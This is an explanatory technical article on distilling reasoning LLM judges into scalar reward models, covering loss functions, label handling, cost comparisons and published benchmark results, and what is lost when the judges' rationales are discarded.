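# Distilling Generative Judges into Scalar Reward Models, and What Happens to the Reasons

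## Judges that write reasons and reward models that return a number

A reward model scores the answers that a language model writes during training, so that training can make good answers more common. A traditional reward model returns only a number. A generative judge is a language model that does the same job by writing an assessment of each answer and ending with a verdict. Writing assessments is slow and costs money, so developers often run a judge once over a large collection of answers and train a cheaper model to reproduce its verdicts. The cheaper model supplies the scores from then on, without writing any reasons. The judge's reasons stay in a log, attached to the answers that the judge read.

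### Learning from a reward

A language model first learns to continue text. Later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, teach it to answer questions well. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer to a prompt, and a scorer assigns the answer a number called the reward. An optimizer then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats over many batches of prompts. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*.

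A simple program can score some tasks, for example by comparing the answer to a sum with the known result or by running code against tests. No such program can tell whether medical advice is sound and clear. The older solution was to show people pairs of answers, ask which they preferred, and train a reward model to predict their choices. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) notes that RLHF differs from reinforcement learning in games and robotics because the score comes from a learned model, which can be wrong, rather than from a fixed rule like that of a game. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model, to keep it from over-fitting to the reward model.

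The reward model also usually gives the whole answer a single score. A reply about a medicine may state the dose correctly, omit a dangerous interaction and have a pleasant tone, and the policy receives one number for all three.

### The scalar reward model

Developers build a *scalar reward model* by attaching a linear head to a trained language model. The model processes a prompt and an answer in a single pass, computing a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, at every token (a word or piece of a word). The linear head multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products to get the reward. The model generates no words. Some papers, including *RRC* (2026), call such models discriminative.

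The training data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the better one. Nobody has to say how good an answer is in absolute terms. What connects the comparisons to a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of item a beating item b is a's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is e raised to the power of a reward r, this becomes:

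P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training looks for weights that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair that means reducing the loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

Suppose the model scores the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other with a force proportional to one minus the probability, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore changes it very little.

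Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability and loss. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and a single reward means little without others from the same model to compare it with. Skywork, a developer of openly available reward models, publishes an example based on a school problem in which three people share nine apples. One answer gives three apples each, and the other divides by two and arrives at 4.5. Skywork's larger model scores the correct answer 0.5625 and the wrong one −8.5, while its smaller model scores them 13.6875 and −9.1875. Both models put the correct answer far ahead, but their scores for it differ by about 13 points, and neither score shows where the wrong answer went wrong.

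Reinforcement learning can use such numbers because it, too, can work from comparisons. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Adding a constant to every score therefore does not change the result, and the policy learns from how well each answer scored relative to the others.

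### The judge

A *judge* is a language model that compares or scores answers by generating text. Developers give it the prompt, one or more answers, and instructions on what to look for. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark that relied on a judge. They require the model to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the length of the answers. The model must write a short explanation before it outputs A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie.

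The explanation is the *rationale*, which many papers call a critique. The letter is the *verdict*, the part of the output that developers can use as a label. Other judges produce other kinds of verdict. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, distinguish pairwise judges, which pick the best answer, from pointwise judges, which give each answer its own score. Their judge is pointwise. It writes a critique, from which an extraction step takes a whole number between 1 and 10 for each answer. A verdict can also be a probability distribution over the scores or over the two answers, which shows how close the call was.

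Training uses only the judge's verdict, whatever its form. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a large judge to score a small policy's answers directly during reinforcement learning. The judge returns an integer from 1 to 5 and a string of reasoning. The reward is (score − 1) / 4, so a 4 becomes 0.75 regardless of what the reasoning string contains.

The rationale may still affect the score, because the judge writes it before the verdict. A judge generates one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so the rationale is part of the judge's input when it produces the verdict. The rationale could therefore influence the verdict, but this does not establish that it decides the verdict. The usual training does little to settle whether it does. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the standard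 reinforcement learning recipe for judges, which rewards a judge if its final verdict matches a reference label. Every token receives the same credit, and nothing directly supervises how the judge chooses and weighs its criteria. A judge that reaches the right verdict through a poor argument therefore earns the same reward as one that reaches it through a good argument.

A scalar reward model produces no intermediate text for a reader to dispute, and it normally returns the same number every time for the same prompt and answer. A judge that samples its words at random can write different critiques of the same answer and arrive at different scores. Liu and colleagues use this variation by running their judge several times and adding up the results. Such a judge generates hundreds of tokens per judgment, according to Wu and colleagues, while a scalar model needs a single calculation.

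### From judge to student

*Distillation* means training one model to reproduce another model's outputs. Lambert explains that in the original technique, a small "student" network learned to match the full set of probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigned to the possible outputs. People now use the word for almost any training on a stronger model's outputs. Here the judge is the teacher, and the *student* is the reward model, normally a scalar one, that learns from the judge's verdicts. The judge also outputs a rationale, but the basic method does not train the student on it.

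Developers first collect prompts and have various models answer them. The judge reads the answers in pairs, writes a rationale for each pair and gives a verdict. The developers keep the prompt, the two answers and the verdict as a training example, and fit the student to these examples with the Bradley-Terry loss or a related one. They then freeze the student's weights and start reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes new answers and the student scores them. The judge is not used in this stage unless the developers decide to bring it back.

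Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, call distilling preferences from generative models "a standard practice" and attribute it to the cost and delay of querying a large judge. They also complain that most versions use the teacher only as a binary classifier. The practice began before it was common to ask judges for reasons. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a language model to choose between two answers according to a written principle, then trained a reward model on the choices. Lambert notes that with earlier models, developers could get the label by prompting with "The answer is:" and checking whether A or B was the more probable next token. It is now more common to have the model explain its reasoning before it chooses. Rationales were therefore added to a pipeline that already worked without them, and the training step that followed had no way to use them.

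Much of a judge's assessment can be lost in distillation, as a system from Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform, shows. One task in the *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) is to write short captions that explain why a product might interest a shopper. The judge consists of several model calls. Separate evaluators rate each caption on seven dimensions, such as relevance, factuality and timeliness, and a "senior reviewer" merges their findings into one of three grades: Superior, Average or Bad. The student starts from the judge's own weights, with a scalar head replacing the part that generates text, and learns to rank Superior captions above Average ones and Average above Bad. The training loss uses only the grades, so it treats a caption graded Bad for a factual error the same as one graded Bad for being out of date.

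*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, instead describes dropping scalar reward models. For tasks that no program can check, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model and scores the answers during reinforcement learning. Each reward can therefore come with a written evaluation, which a distilled student cannot provide.

### A reward of 3.1

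In a hypothetical case, a company is training a policy to answer health questions and first has a judge compare answers from several existing models. One prompt asks how much of a certain medicine an adult may take. Answer 1 is 80 words long and gives a dose that is far too high, while answer 2 is 230 words long and gives the correct dose. The judge prefers answer 2 and writes that the dose in answer 1 is wrong and could do harm. The company stores this rationale in a log and trains a student on the prompt, the two answers and the verdict, along with many thousands of other examples.

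Suppose the student scores answer 1 at 0.8 and answer 2 at 2.3. The difference is 1.5 and the loss, as before, is 0.20. The student could arrive at those scores by responding to the dose, but a student that gave one point per hundred words, ignoring the medicine, would produce the same scores and the same loss. The judge's rationale distinguishes the two cases because it mentions the dose and not the length, but the student wasn't trained on it. Training pairs in which the better answer is shorter would raise the loss of a student that only counts words. A real student will probably rely on a mixture of features that nobody chose or wrote down.

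Weeks later, well into reinforcement learning, the policy answers a question about a different medicine, and the student gives the answer a reward of 3.1. Someone at the company sees the reward and asks why the answer received it.

The reward of 3.1 is little help on its own. If another answer to the same question had a reward of 1.1, the student's estimated probability that the new answer is the preferred one would be 88 percent, but that wouldn't explain why. The company does have the log, which contains thousands of plain-language reasons for preferring one answer to another, many of them about doses. But the judge wrote all of them before the new answer existed, and the student wrote none. Can they still explain the student's reward?

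## How a judge's verdicts are used to train a scalar reward model

Whether the company can use its log to explain the reward of 3.1 depends partly on how much of each judgment the student reward model was trained on. Developers choose what to keep at several steps between the first pair of answers and the finished model. They discard most of the judge's output, including the rationale.

### Sampling the answers

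Developers need at least two answers to each prompt. In RM-Distiller, Zhou and colleagues collect answers from models of different families and sizes, then draw two at random for each prompt. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, sampled both answers from the model they were about to train with reinforcement learning. They suspected that the student would do better if its training answers resembled the ones it would later score, at least early in the run. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that generating new answers to existing prompts cost too much, so for *Skywork-Reward-V2* they gathered 40 million pairs that other people had already published.

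Two answers drawn independently usually differ in several ways. One may be longer, better formatted and more accurate, and a student can learn to reward any of those features. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by having the teacher repair the rejected answer with as few changes as possible. In their example, a user asks how to get the last element of a Python list called L. The rejected answer recommends L[0], which returns the first element, and the repaired answer is the same sentence with L[-1]. Length and style can't explain a preference between the two, so the pair carries some of the information that a judge would otherwise have put in its rationale.

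The prompt and the two answers are the only parts of the record that go into the student's training set uncompressed.

### Reading a label from the judge's probabilities

In the simpler version of Constitutional AI, the judge wrote no reasons. Bai and colleagues gave a language model a conversation, a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful reply, and two possible replies labelled (A) and (B). The prompt ended with "The answer is:". They took the model's probabilities for A and B as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 1, so 0.42 and 0.28, for instance, would become 0.6 and 0.4.

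The researchers used these two probabilities as a *soft label* to train a preference model, Anthropic's name for a scalar reward model. A *hard label* would record 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Soft labels gave much better results, and the researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 0.7 would be right about 70 percent of the time.

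For each comparison, the researchers drew one of 16 principles at random. They found that this made the preference model more robust than using a single principle throughout. But the preference model scores a conversation without seeing any principle, so it learns a blend of all 16, and nobody can trace a reward back to one of them. The blend also includes human opinion, because the training set combined 182,831 comparisons labelled by the judge for harmlessness with 135,296 labelled by people for helpfulness.

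### Asking for reasons first

Bai and colleagues also tried having the judge reason in writing before choosing, which made larger models noticeably more accurate on a test of 438 comparisons. But when the judge chose, it had usually already written which option was better, so it gave that option a probability close to 1. These soft labels no longer reflected how often the judge was right, and policies trained with them gave more extreme responses.

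The researchers solved this by clamping the probabilities, raising any below 0.4 to 0.4 and lowering any above 0.6 to 0.6. A looser clamp of 0.2 to 0.8 helped only slightly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a student matches a probability p when the gap between its two scores is log(p / (1 − p)), so the tighter clamp reduces the target gap for a probability of 0.98 from 3.89 to 0.41. Because nearly all the reasoned probabilities had been close to 0 or 1, nearly all of them must have ended up at exactly 0.4 or 0.6. The labels still recorded which reply had won, but hardly anything about how clear the win was.

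A judge that reasons can still produce a graded label if it writes several rationales for the same pair and the results are averaged. If four out of five favour A, the average probability for A will be around 0.8. This multiplies the computation needed for labelling, and the results are mixed. Averaging five samples gave Bai and colleagues a small further gain in accuracy. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), the judge's agreement with people on summary comparisons fell from 78.0 percent with a single rationale to 72.8 percent with an average of 16 rationales sampled with high randomness.

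In their work on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), Lee and colleagues at Google used a two-step prompt to get a rationale and then a label from the judge. In the summarization task, the judge first received a Reddit post, two summaries and a request to explain which was better, considering coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. It wrote an explanation, which averaged 61 tokens. The researchers then appended the explanation to the original prompt, added the ending "Preferred Response=" and submitted the result to the judge. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token, without generating any text, and rescaled them into a soft label such as [0.6, 0.4].

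The judge's rationale can influence the label, but the student reward model takes only the post and a summary as input. Lee and colleagues write that training a reward model on AI labels "can be viewed as a form of model distillation".

The rationales made these labels only slightly better. With basic instructions, asking for a rationale raised the judge's agreement with people on summaries from 76.1 to 77.5 percent. With detailed instructions, it rose from 77.4 to 78.0 percent. The better labels didn't make the student more accurate. A student trained on labels from the basic prompt agreed with people on 77.9 percent of held-out pairs, compared with 74.2 percent for one trained on labels from the detailed prompt with rationales. Yet after reinforcement learning, people preferred the policy trained with the second student 59 percent of the time.

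Later work on judges supports using the probabilities rather than the single most likely verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared a judge's most probable score with the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With the average, prompts without written reasoning also beat prompts with it in 30 of 40 cases, probably because reasoning concentrates the probability on one verdict, as Bai and colleagues found, and the average then adds little information.

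*TrustJudge* (2025) explains that using only the most probable score ignores the probabilities a judge gives to other scores. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60 percent chance of deserving a 4 and a 40 percent chance of deserving a 5, and another answer a 60 percent chance of a 4 and a 40 percent chance of a 3. The most probable score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) likewise found that scores computed from the whole distribution usually beat single decoded scores. The best range of scores to offer the judge varied by judge and dataset.

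### Cancelling order effects

Judges sometimes favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured this by showing judges each pair of answers in both orders. Their largest judge picked the same position both times for 18 percent of pairs, and their smallest did so for 56 percent. In these cases, the largest judge mostly favoured the first answer, while the smallest almost always favoured the second.

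Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the two results cancels a judge's constant preference for one position. If answer A gets a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, its label is 0.6. The average also hides the disagreement between the two orders, since a judge that gave A 0.6 both times would produce the same label.

The log also becomes harder to interpret. The judge writes a separate rationale for each order, so in the inconsistent case one rationale supports A and the other supports B. The label of 0.6 averages the two conclusions, and neither rationale explains it.

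Liu, Zeng and colleagues randomize the order of the answers instead. A judge's preference for the first position can still make individual labels wrong, but the errors go in both directions across the dataset rather than consistently helping one kind of answer.

### Filtering the labels

Developers rarely train on every pair they have labelled. Zhou and colleagues keep a repaired pair only if the judge's scores for the two answers differ by more than a set amount and the repair changed enough of the text. This removes pairs that offer little contrast, including near ties, so the student is trained on few pairs whose answers deserve almost the same score.

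The filtering behind Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of eight openly released reward models, is much more elaborate. Liu, Zeng and colleagues first had people verify a relatively small set of pairs, using search engines and other tools. Judges including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 then labelled more pairs, and the researchers later added stronger models. For each new pair, the prompt contained up to eight similar pairs that people had already labelled. Each judge voted several times, and the researchers combined the votes within each model and then across models.

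Language models also wrote notes on these pairs, covering the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what qualities the user would want, and how to decide between the answers. Both the people and the judges used the notes as guidance. The student was trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and did not receive the notes or the vote counts.

For the tens of millions of remaining pairs, the researchers compared the published label with the preference predicted by a reward model from the earlier stage. If the two matched, they kept the label without using a judge, and if they differed, they relied on the judges' verdicts. A second reward model, trained only on pairs verified by people, provided another check. The researchers kept about 26 million of the 40 million pairs. Roughly 5 million of those passed the consistency checks without any new labelling, so they have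 no judge's rationale, and even a complete log of the judges' work would cover only part of this student's training data.

The judges contributed little without human help. In an experiment on the first round of the procedure, filtering with judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues say could be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the judges' prompts improved on plain judge labelling by 0.9 points. The best finished model averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks, but given these differences, the finished models' success is weak evidence for training on unaided judges.

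Liu, Zeng and colleagues also describe a side effect of leaving out the criteria. In early experiments, which they call under-studied, reward models trained on a mix of pairs reflecting opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant features such as text format. If some labels favour brief answers and others favour detailed ones, a student without access to the preference behind each label has no consistent rule to learn. Writing down the preference for each pair in advance helped the researchers avoid such conflicts.

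### Four training targets

The loss function affects what the student can learn from the surviving labels. Suppose the company from the earlier example has another pair of answers about a medicine. Both give the correct dose, but answer A is a little clearer than answer B. The judge gives A a 0.6 probability of being better. On a scale of 1 to 10, it gives A an average score of 8 and B an average of 7. Partway through training, the student scores A 1.5 points above B. As before, this gap corresponds to a 0.82 probability that A is better.

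With a **hard preference**, the developers record only that A won and use the Bradley-Terry loss, which is again 0.20 for a gap of 1.5. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the scores further apart even though the judge rated the answers as close. This pair has the same target as the pair in which one answer gave a dangerous dose. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the label doesn't record which qualities decided the preference or how much each one mattered. The student has to learn this from patterns across many similar pairs, which is how it could come to reward length, as in the earlier example.

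**Soft preference.** The developers keep the judge's probability q and use cross-entropy, which measures how poorly the student's probability p predicts it:

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), where p = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

With q = 0.6 and p = 0.82, the loss is 0.80. It reaches its minimum of 0.67 when p is also 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between the two scores. Training therefore pulls the scores closer together. If the developers had rounded the judge's probability to 1, training would push the same scores further apart.

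A soft label combines the size of the quality difference with the judge's uncertainty. A probability of 0.6 can mean that A is slightly better, or that one answer is much better but the judge can't reliably identify which.

**Score margin.** Zhou and colleagues ask the teacher to score both answers and train the student to reproduce the difference between the scores, s(A) − s(B):

loss = ((r(A) − r(B)) − (s(A) − s(B)))²

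The reward model's gap is 1.5 and the judge's margin is 1, so the loss is (1.5 − 1)², or 0.25, and training reduces the gap to 1. One point of reward now corresponds to one point on the judge's scale, though the zero point remains arbitrary. The loss also treats the judge's margin as exact, so a margin of 1 that the judge would repeat every time has the same effect as a margin of 1 between two very uncertain scores.

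**Score distribution.** The student can instead predict how likely the judge is to give each possible score. The usual loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ:

loss = sum over all scores s of q(s) × log(q(s) / p(s))

Here q(s) is the judge's probability for a score and p(s) is the student's. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 7 with probability 0.2, an 8 with 0.6 and a 9 with 0.2, while the student gives those scores probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Both distributions average 8, so a loss that compared only the averages would be zero. The KL divergence is 0.38 because the student is less certain than the judge. This target also applies to one answer at a time, so the student learns the judge's absolute scale as well as the differences between answers.

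A student of this kind outputs a probability for each possible score. To get a single reward, developers usually average the scores, weighted by those probabilities. Averaging removes the uncertainty that the student learned from the judge, so the policy is trained without it.

### Freezing the student

In the Constitutional AI experiments, the frozen preference model scored replies to many more prompts than the judge had covered. Bai and colleagues had the judge compare one pair of replies for each of 182,831 prompts. The reinforcement learning runs reused those prompts and added 965,442 written by a model. The judge had compared no replies to the added prompts, and the policy wrote new replies to the earlier ones too. The preference model supplied the reward for all of these replies.

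### A student that learns the outcome of reasoning

In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) apply the distribution target to a judge that reasons. Their reward model scores images generated from text prompts. They argue that reward models "need to reproduce how a reasoning teacher judges" but don't need to copy its reasoning.

The project starts with human annotators, who rate each image from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, on four criteria: fidelity to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. They consult a long guide with 15 to 20 example images for every whole score on every criterion. They can also compare images made from the same prompt and adjust the scores by half a point. A reward model can't do either, because the example images alone would take up more than 300,000 tokens of its input, and in use it receives only one image at a time.

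The teacher is a 27-billion-parameter model that can read both images and text. Given an image and a criterion, it writes its reasoning and then produces a probability for each score. During reinforcement learning, the teacher writes several judgments of each image. It earns more reward when its average score is close to the human score, and also when the score gap between two images for the same prompt matches the human gap. Training also uses loss terms that act directly on the score probabilities and the gaps, without going through the reasoning. Jin and colleagues match the gaps because a Bradley-Terry loss can keep widening them, even when both images' scores should stay close to the human scores.

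The student has 9 billion parameters. It receives the same prompt, image and criterion, and learns to produce the teacher's score distribution immediately. Its loss is the KL divergence from the previous example:

loss = average of KL(teacher's distribution after reasoning ‖ student's distribution without reasoning)

The judge's reasoning affects the student only through the scores that follow it. At inference, the student's reward is the mean of its predicted score distribution. Producing that reward takes one output token, compared with about 750 for models of the same size that write out their reasoning.

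Jin and colleagues tested the models on images that their annotators had scored. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each model ranked two images for the same prompt in the same order as the annotators did.

| Training method | 27B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.4 | 65.6 |
| Human scores only, no reasoning | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| RewardDance, an earlier reward-modeling method | 84.3 | 78.2 |
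| Standard GRPO, with reasoning | 86.0 | 77.0 |
| The Z-Reward teacher's method, with reasoning | 89.6 | 84.0 |
| Learning to reason with feedback from the 27B teacher | – | 83.1 |
| Learning the 27B teacher's score distribution | – | 88.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, where two 9B models learned from the same teacher. One wrote its own reasoning and was trained to make each token more or less likely according to the teacher's probabilities. The other learned only the teacher's scores, and it was 5.5 points more accurate on this task. Jin and colleagues suggest that the first model wasn't good enough at reasoning to produce the arguments that the teacher could have reinforced.

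The student agrees with people on 88.6 percent of pairs, close to the teacher's 89.6 percent, but these figures don't determine how often the two models agree with each other. The teacher is wrong on 10.4 percent of pairs and the student on 11.4 percent, so they could disagree on anywhere from about 1 percent of pairs, if the student repeats all of the teacher's errors, to nearly 22 percent, if they are never wrong on the same pair.

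It is also unclear how much of the student's gain comes from the teacher's reasoning. None of the other 9B models was trained on the score distribution of a 27B teacher that scored images without reasoning, so the gain could come partly from the teacher's size or from the richer labels. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's final score may sometimes depend less on the reasoning written before it than on the loss terms that train the scores directly. They say this seems to happen in a minority of cases and suggest adding consistency checks.

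Jin and colleagues used the student to train an image generator, adjusting the generator's weights to raise the student's predicted scores. Annotators who didn't know which model had made each image then compared the new generator's images with the original's on 400 new prompts. The share of prompts on which they preferred the new generator was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share on which they preferred the original. The student's rewards can therefore improve a generator, but the comparison doesn't show whether the teacher's own rewards would have improved it more.

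### What each target preserves

Recent reward models use most of these targets. Skywork-Reward-V2 uses hard preferences, RM-Distiller uses score margins, and Z-Reward uses score distributions. The Taobao caption model described earlier learns the order of three grades. Developers can keep sub-scores with any target if they train a separate output for each criterion, as Jin and colleagues do by asking the student about one criterion at a time. None of the four losses includes a term for the rationale's text.

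| Target | Order | Strength | Uncertainty | Sub-scores | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard preference | Yes | No | No | Only with separate labels for each criterion | No |
| Soft preference | Yes | Partly, mixed with uncertainty | Partly, mixed with strength | Only with separate labels for each criterion | No |
| Score margin | Yes | Yes | No | Only with separate margins for each criterion | No |
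| Score distribution | Yes, through the average scores | Yes | Yes, until the developers average it into a reward | Only with separate distributions for each criterion | No |

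## Why developers train a student instead of querying the judge

The usual argument for training a student on the judge's verdicts alone is that querying the judge throughout reinforcement learning would be too slow or too expensive, that the student is nearly as accurate, and that training needs only a score. Each of these claims holds only in some settings.

### What the rationales cost

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run small enough to serve as a worked example. At each step, the policy wrote 8 answers to each of 32 prompts. Training lasted up to 1,000 steps, so a full run produces 256,000 answers to score. Suppose a prompt and its answer total 500 tokens, the judge writes a 500-token rationale, and the judge and the student are the same size.

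The student reads 500 tokens per answer. The judge reads the same 500 and writes 500 more, so it does about twice as much arithmetic. The difference in time is much larger, because a model can read existing tokens all at once but has to write new ones one at a time. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, each rationale takes 10 seconds. If the hardware can write all 256 rationales of a step in parallel, the judge adds 10 seconds to every step, or 2.8 hours to the run. If it can write only 32 at a time, the judge adds 22 hours. A student that scores the whole batch in one second adds 17 minutes.

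A judge needs more computation to compare answers than to score them one by one. Aggarwal and colleagues describe one method that compares every answer with a randomly chosen answer from the same group, and another that compares all pairs in the group. Both methods show the judge each pair in both orders.

| Source of the reward | Judgments per prompt | Judgments per run | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
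| Student | 8 | 256,000 | 0 |
| Judge, one answer at a time | 8 | 256,000 | 128 million |
| Judge, each answer against one chosen answer | 14 | 448,000 | 224 million |
| Judge, all pairs | 56 | 1,792,000 | 896 million |

At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the rationales would cost $1,280 if the judge scored one answer at a time and $8,960 if it compared all pairs.

Distillation also requires the judge to generate text. Labelling 100,000 pairs in both orders takes 200,000 judgments, or 100 million tokens at the same length. That is 78 percent of what the judge would generate by scoring every answer in the run, so a developer who trains only one policy of this size saves little. Reusing the student saves more. Over five such runs, the judge would generate 640 million tokens if used directly, but still only 100 million if distilled. Labelling also happens before the run, so expensive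 hardware doesn't sit idle while the judge generates each reward.

Lee and colleagues point out that training a student also lets developers use a larger judge, because the judge labels the data only once. In their summarization task, the largest judge agreed with people on 78.0 percent of comparisons and the smallest on 62.7 percent.

### Measured differences

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025), a survey, collects published comparisons of scalar and generative reward models. In the most controlled comparison, a scalar model took 18.7 seconds to score 1,000 samples and a generative one took 92.5 seconds, about five times as long. The ratio was almost the same on a second, industrial dataset. In another comparison, the generative model wrote thousands of tokens and took more than 10 seconds per task, while the scalar model took less than 0.1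 seconds. The largest gaps in the survey, roughly 900 and 1,100 times, are in output tokens alone. They overstate the difference in computation because both kinds of model also have to read the prompt and the answer.

Small reward models save computation for a different reason, their size, so they would also use less than a large scalar model. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained models of 400 million parameters that use about a hundredth as much computation per token as larger models on a public leaderboard. Three of them, each specialized in chat, reasoning or safety, averaged 86.4 percent on a benchmark where a scalar model with 70 billion parameters scored 91.0. A single small model trained on all three subjects reached only 75.6. Pan trained the models on existing preference data, without distilling a judge, and let them see both answers at once, which the benchmark's official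 procedure doesn't allow.

Pan also doubts that reinforcement learning is where cost matters most. A large reward model is a one-time expense there, because the finished policy no longer needs it. The expense recurs when a deployed system uses a reward model to choose among several answers to every question.

### Staleness

*Staleness* is a frozen student's loss of accuracy as the policy's answers move away from those in the student's training data. In the medicine example, the policy may eventually write longer answers with more warnings, which few of the training pairs contain. The student still scores these answers, but the scores don't show that the answers differ from its training data. In a related problem, over-optimization, the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors, which can make the scores even less reliable.

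Reward models can be sensitive to unfamiliar text. In an experiment cited by Liu, Xu and colleagues, replacing some words in the answers with random ones reduced a reward model's accuracy from 72.3 to 65.7 percent. A policy's answers change less crudely than that, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what happens in a real training run.

Developers can have the judge label new answers from the current policy and train the student again. This takes time, as Lee and colleagues note, and adds to the cost of using the judge. It also limits the savings from reusing the student across runs. By the fifth run in the example above, the student would be scoring answers from a policy that may have little in common with the models whose answers it was trained on.

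### Direct scores against distilled ones

In 2024, Lee and colleagues tested querying the judge directly, a method they called direct RLAIF. A small language model scored each of the policy's answers during reinforcement learning, without a trained reward model. For comparison, they trained a second policy the usual way, using a student reward model trained on the same language model's labels. The language model was the same size as the policy in both cases.

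Annotators compared each policy's summaries with those of the model both policies had started from. They preferred the directly trained policy's summaries 74 percent of the time and the other policy's 68 percent of the time. In a side-by-side comparison of the two policies, they chose the directly trained one 60 percent of the time. Some of this advantage came from the length of the summaries. After a statistical correction for length, the figures fell to 65 and 59 percent against the starting model, and 56 percent between the two policies.

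Lee and colleagues suggest two causes: the policy received the labeller's own scores instead of a student's imitation of them, and an untrained scorer can't become stale the way a student does. The experiment can't separate the two. It also changed how summaries were judged, since the direct scorer rated one at a time from 1 to 10, while the student's labels came from comparisons of two.

The direct scorer also wrote no reasons. Its prompt, printed in the appendix, asks for a rating of the summary and ends with "SCORE:". The researchers took the probability-weighted average of the possible scores and rescaled it to lie between −1 and 1. By contrast, the student's labels came from a prompt that asked for a written rationale first. People preferred the policy whose rewards involved no written reasoning at any stage.

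Querying a judge directly therefore doesn't have to be slow, and doesn't have to leave an explanation. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the same shortcut for mathematics. Their judge reads the policy's full solution and has to answer only "Yes" or "No". The reward is:

reward = sigmoid((log p(Yes) − log p(No)) / τ)

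The temperature τ controls how sharply the reward responds to the judge's confidence, and rewards below a chosen threshold become zero. With τ = 1 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is 0.8. The judge computes this in a single step, as a scalar model would. With a strong judge, policies trained on these rewards did about as well as policies trained by checking final answers, and better once Shen and colleagues added enough problems without known answers. A developer who only wants to avoid having the judge write out its reasons therefore doesn't need a student, although a large judge still uses more compute per token than a small student.

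### Whether the student is nearly as accurate

The Z-Reward student came within one percentage point of its teacher, but most published comparisons are between scalar models and judges that didn't train them. The results vary with the judge, so writing reasons doesn't by itself make a judge better than a scalar model. In *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 0.693 on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, and DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge, scored 0.690. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 76.5 percent over five benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, compared with 65.2 percent for a smaller version of DeepSeek-GRM and 86.4 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger general-purpose model used as a judge.

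Benchmark accuracy is also a poor predictor of how training turns out. Aggarwal and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used different reward models to train the same small policy (1.7 billion parameters) on 3,000 problems whose answers a simple program can't check. The reward models had no access to reference answers. The last column gives the trained policy's average score on five mathematics competitions.

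| Reward model | Type | Parameters | Policy's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | – | – | 35.2 |
| Athene-RM | Scalar | 8B | 29.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Scalar | 8B | 36.0 |
| AceMath-RM | Scalar | 7B | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Judge, prompted | 8B | 35.7 |
| Qwen3 | Judge, prompted | 1.7B | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS | Judge, prompted | 120B | 41.3 |
| Qwen3 | Judge, prompted | 32B | 41.9 |
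| Qwen3 | Judge, trained for the task | 32B | 43.4 |

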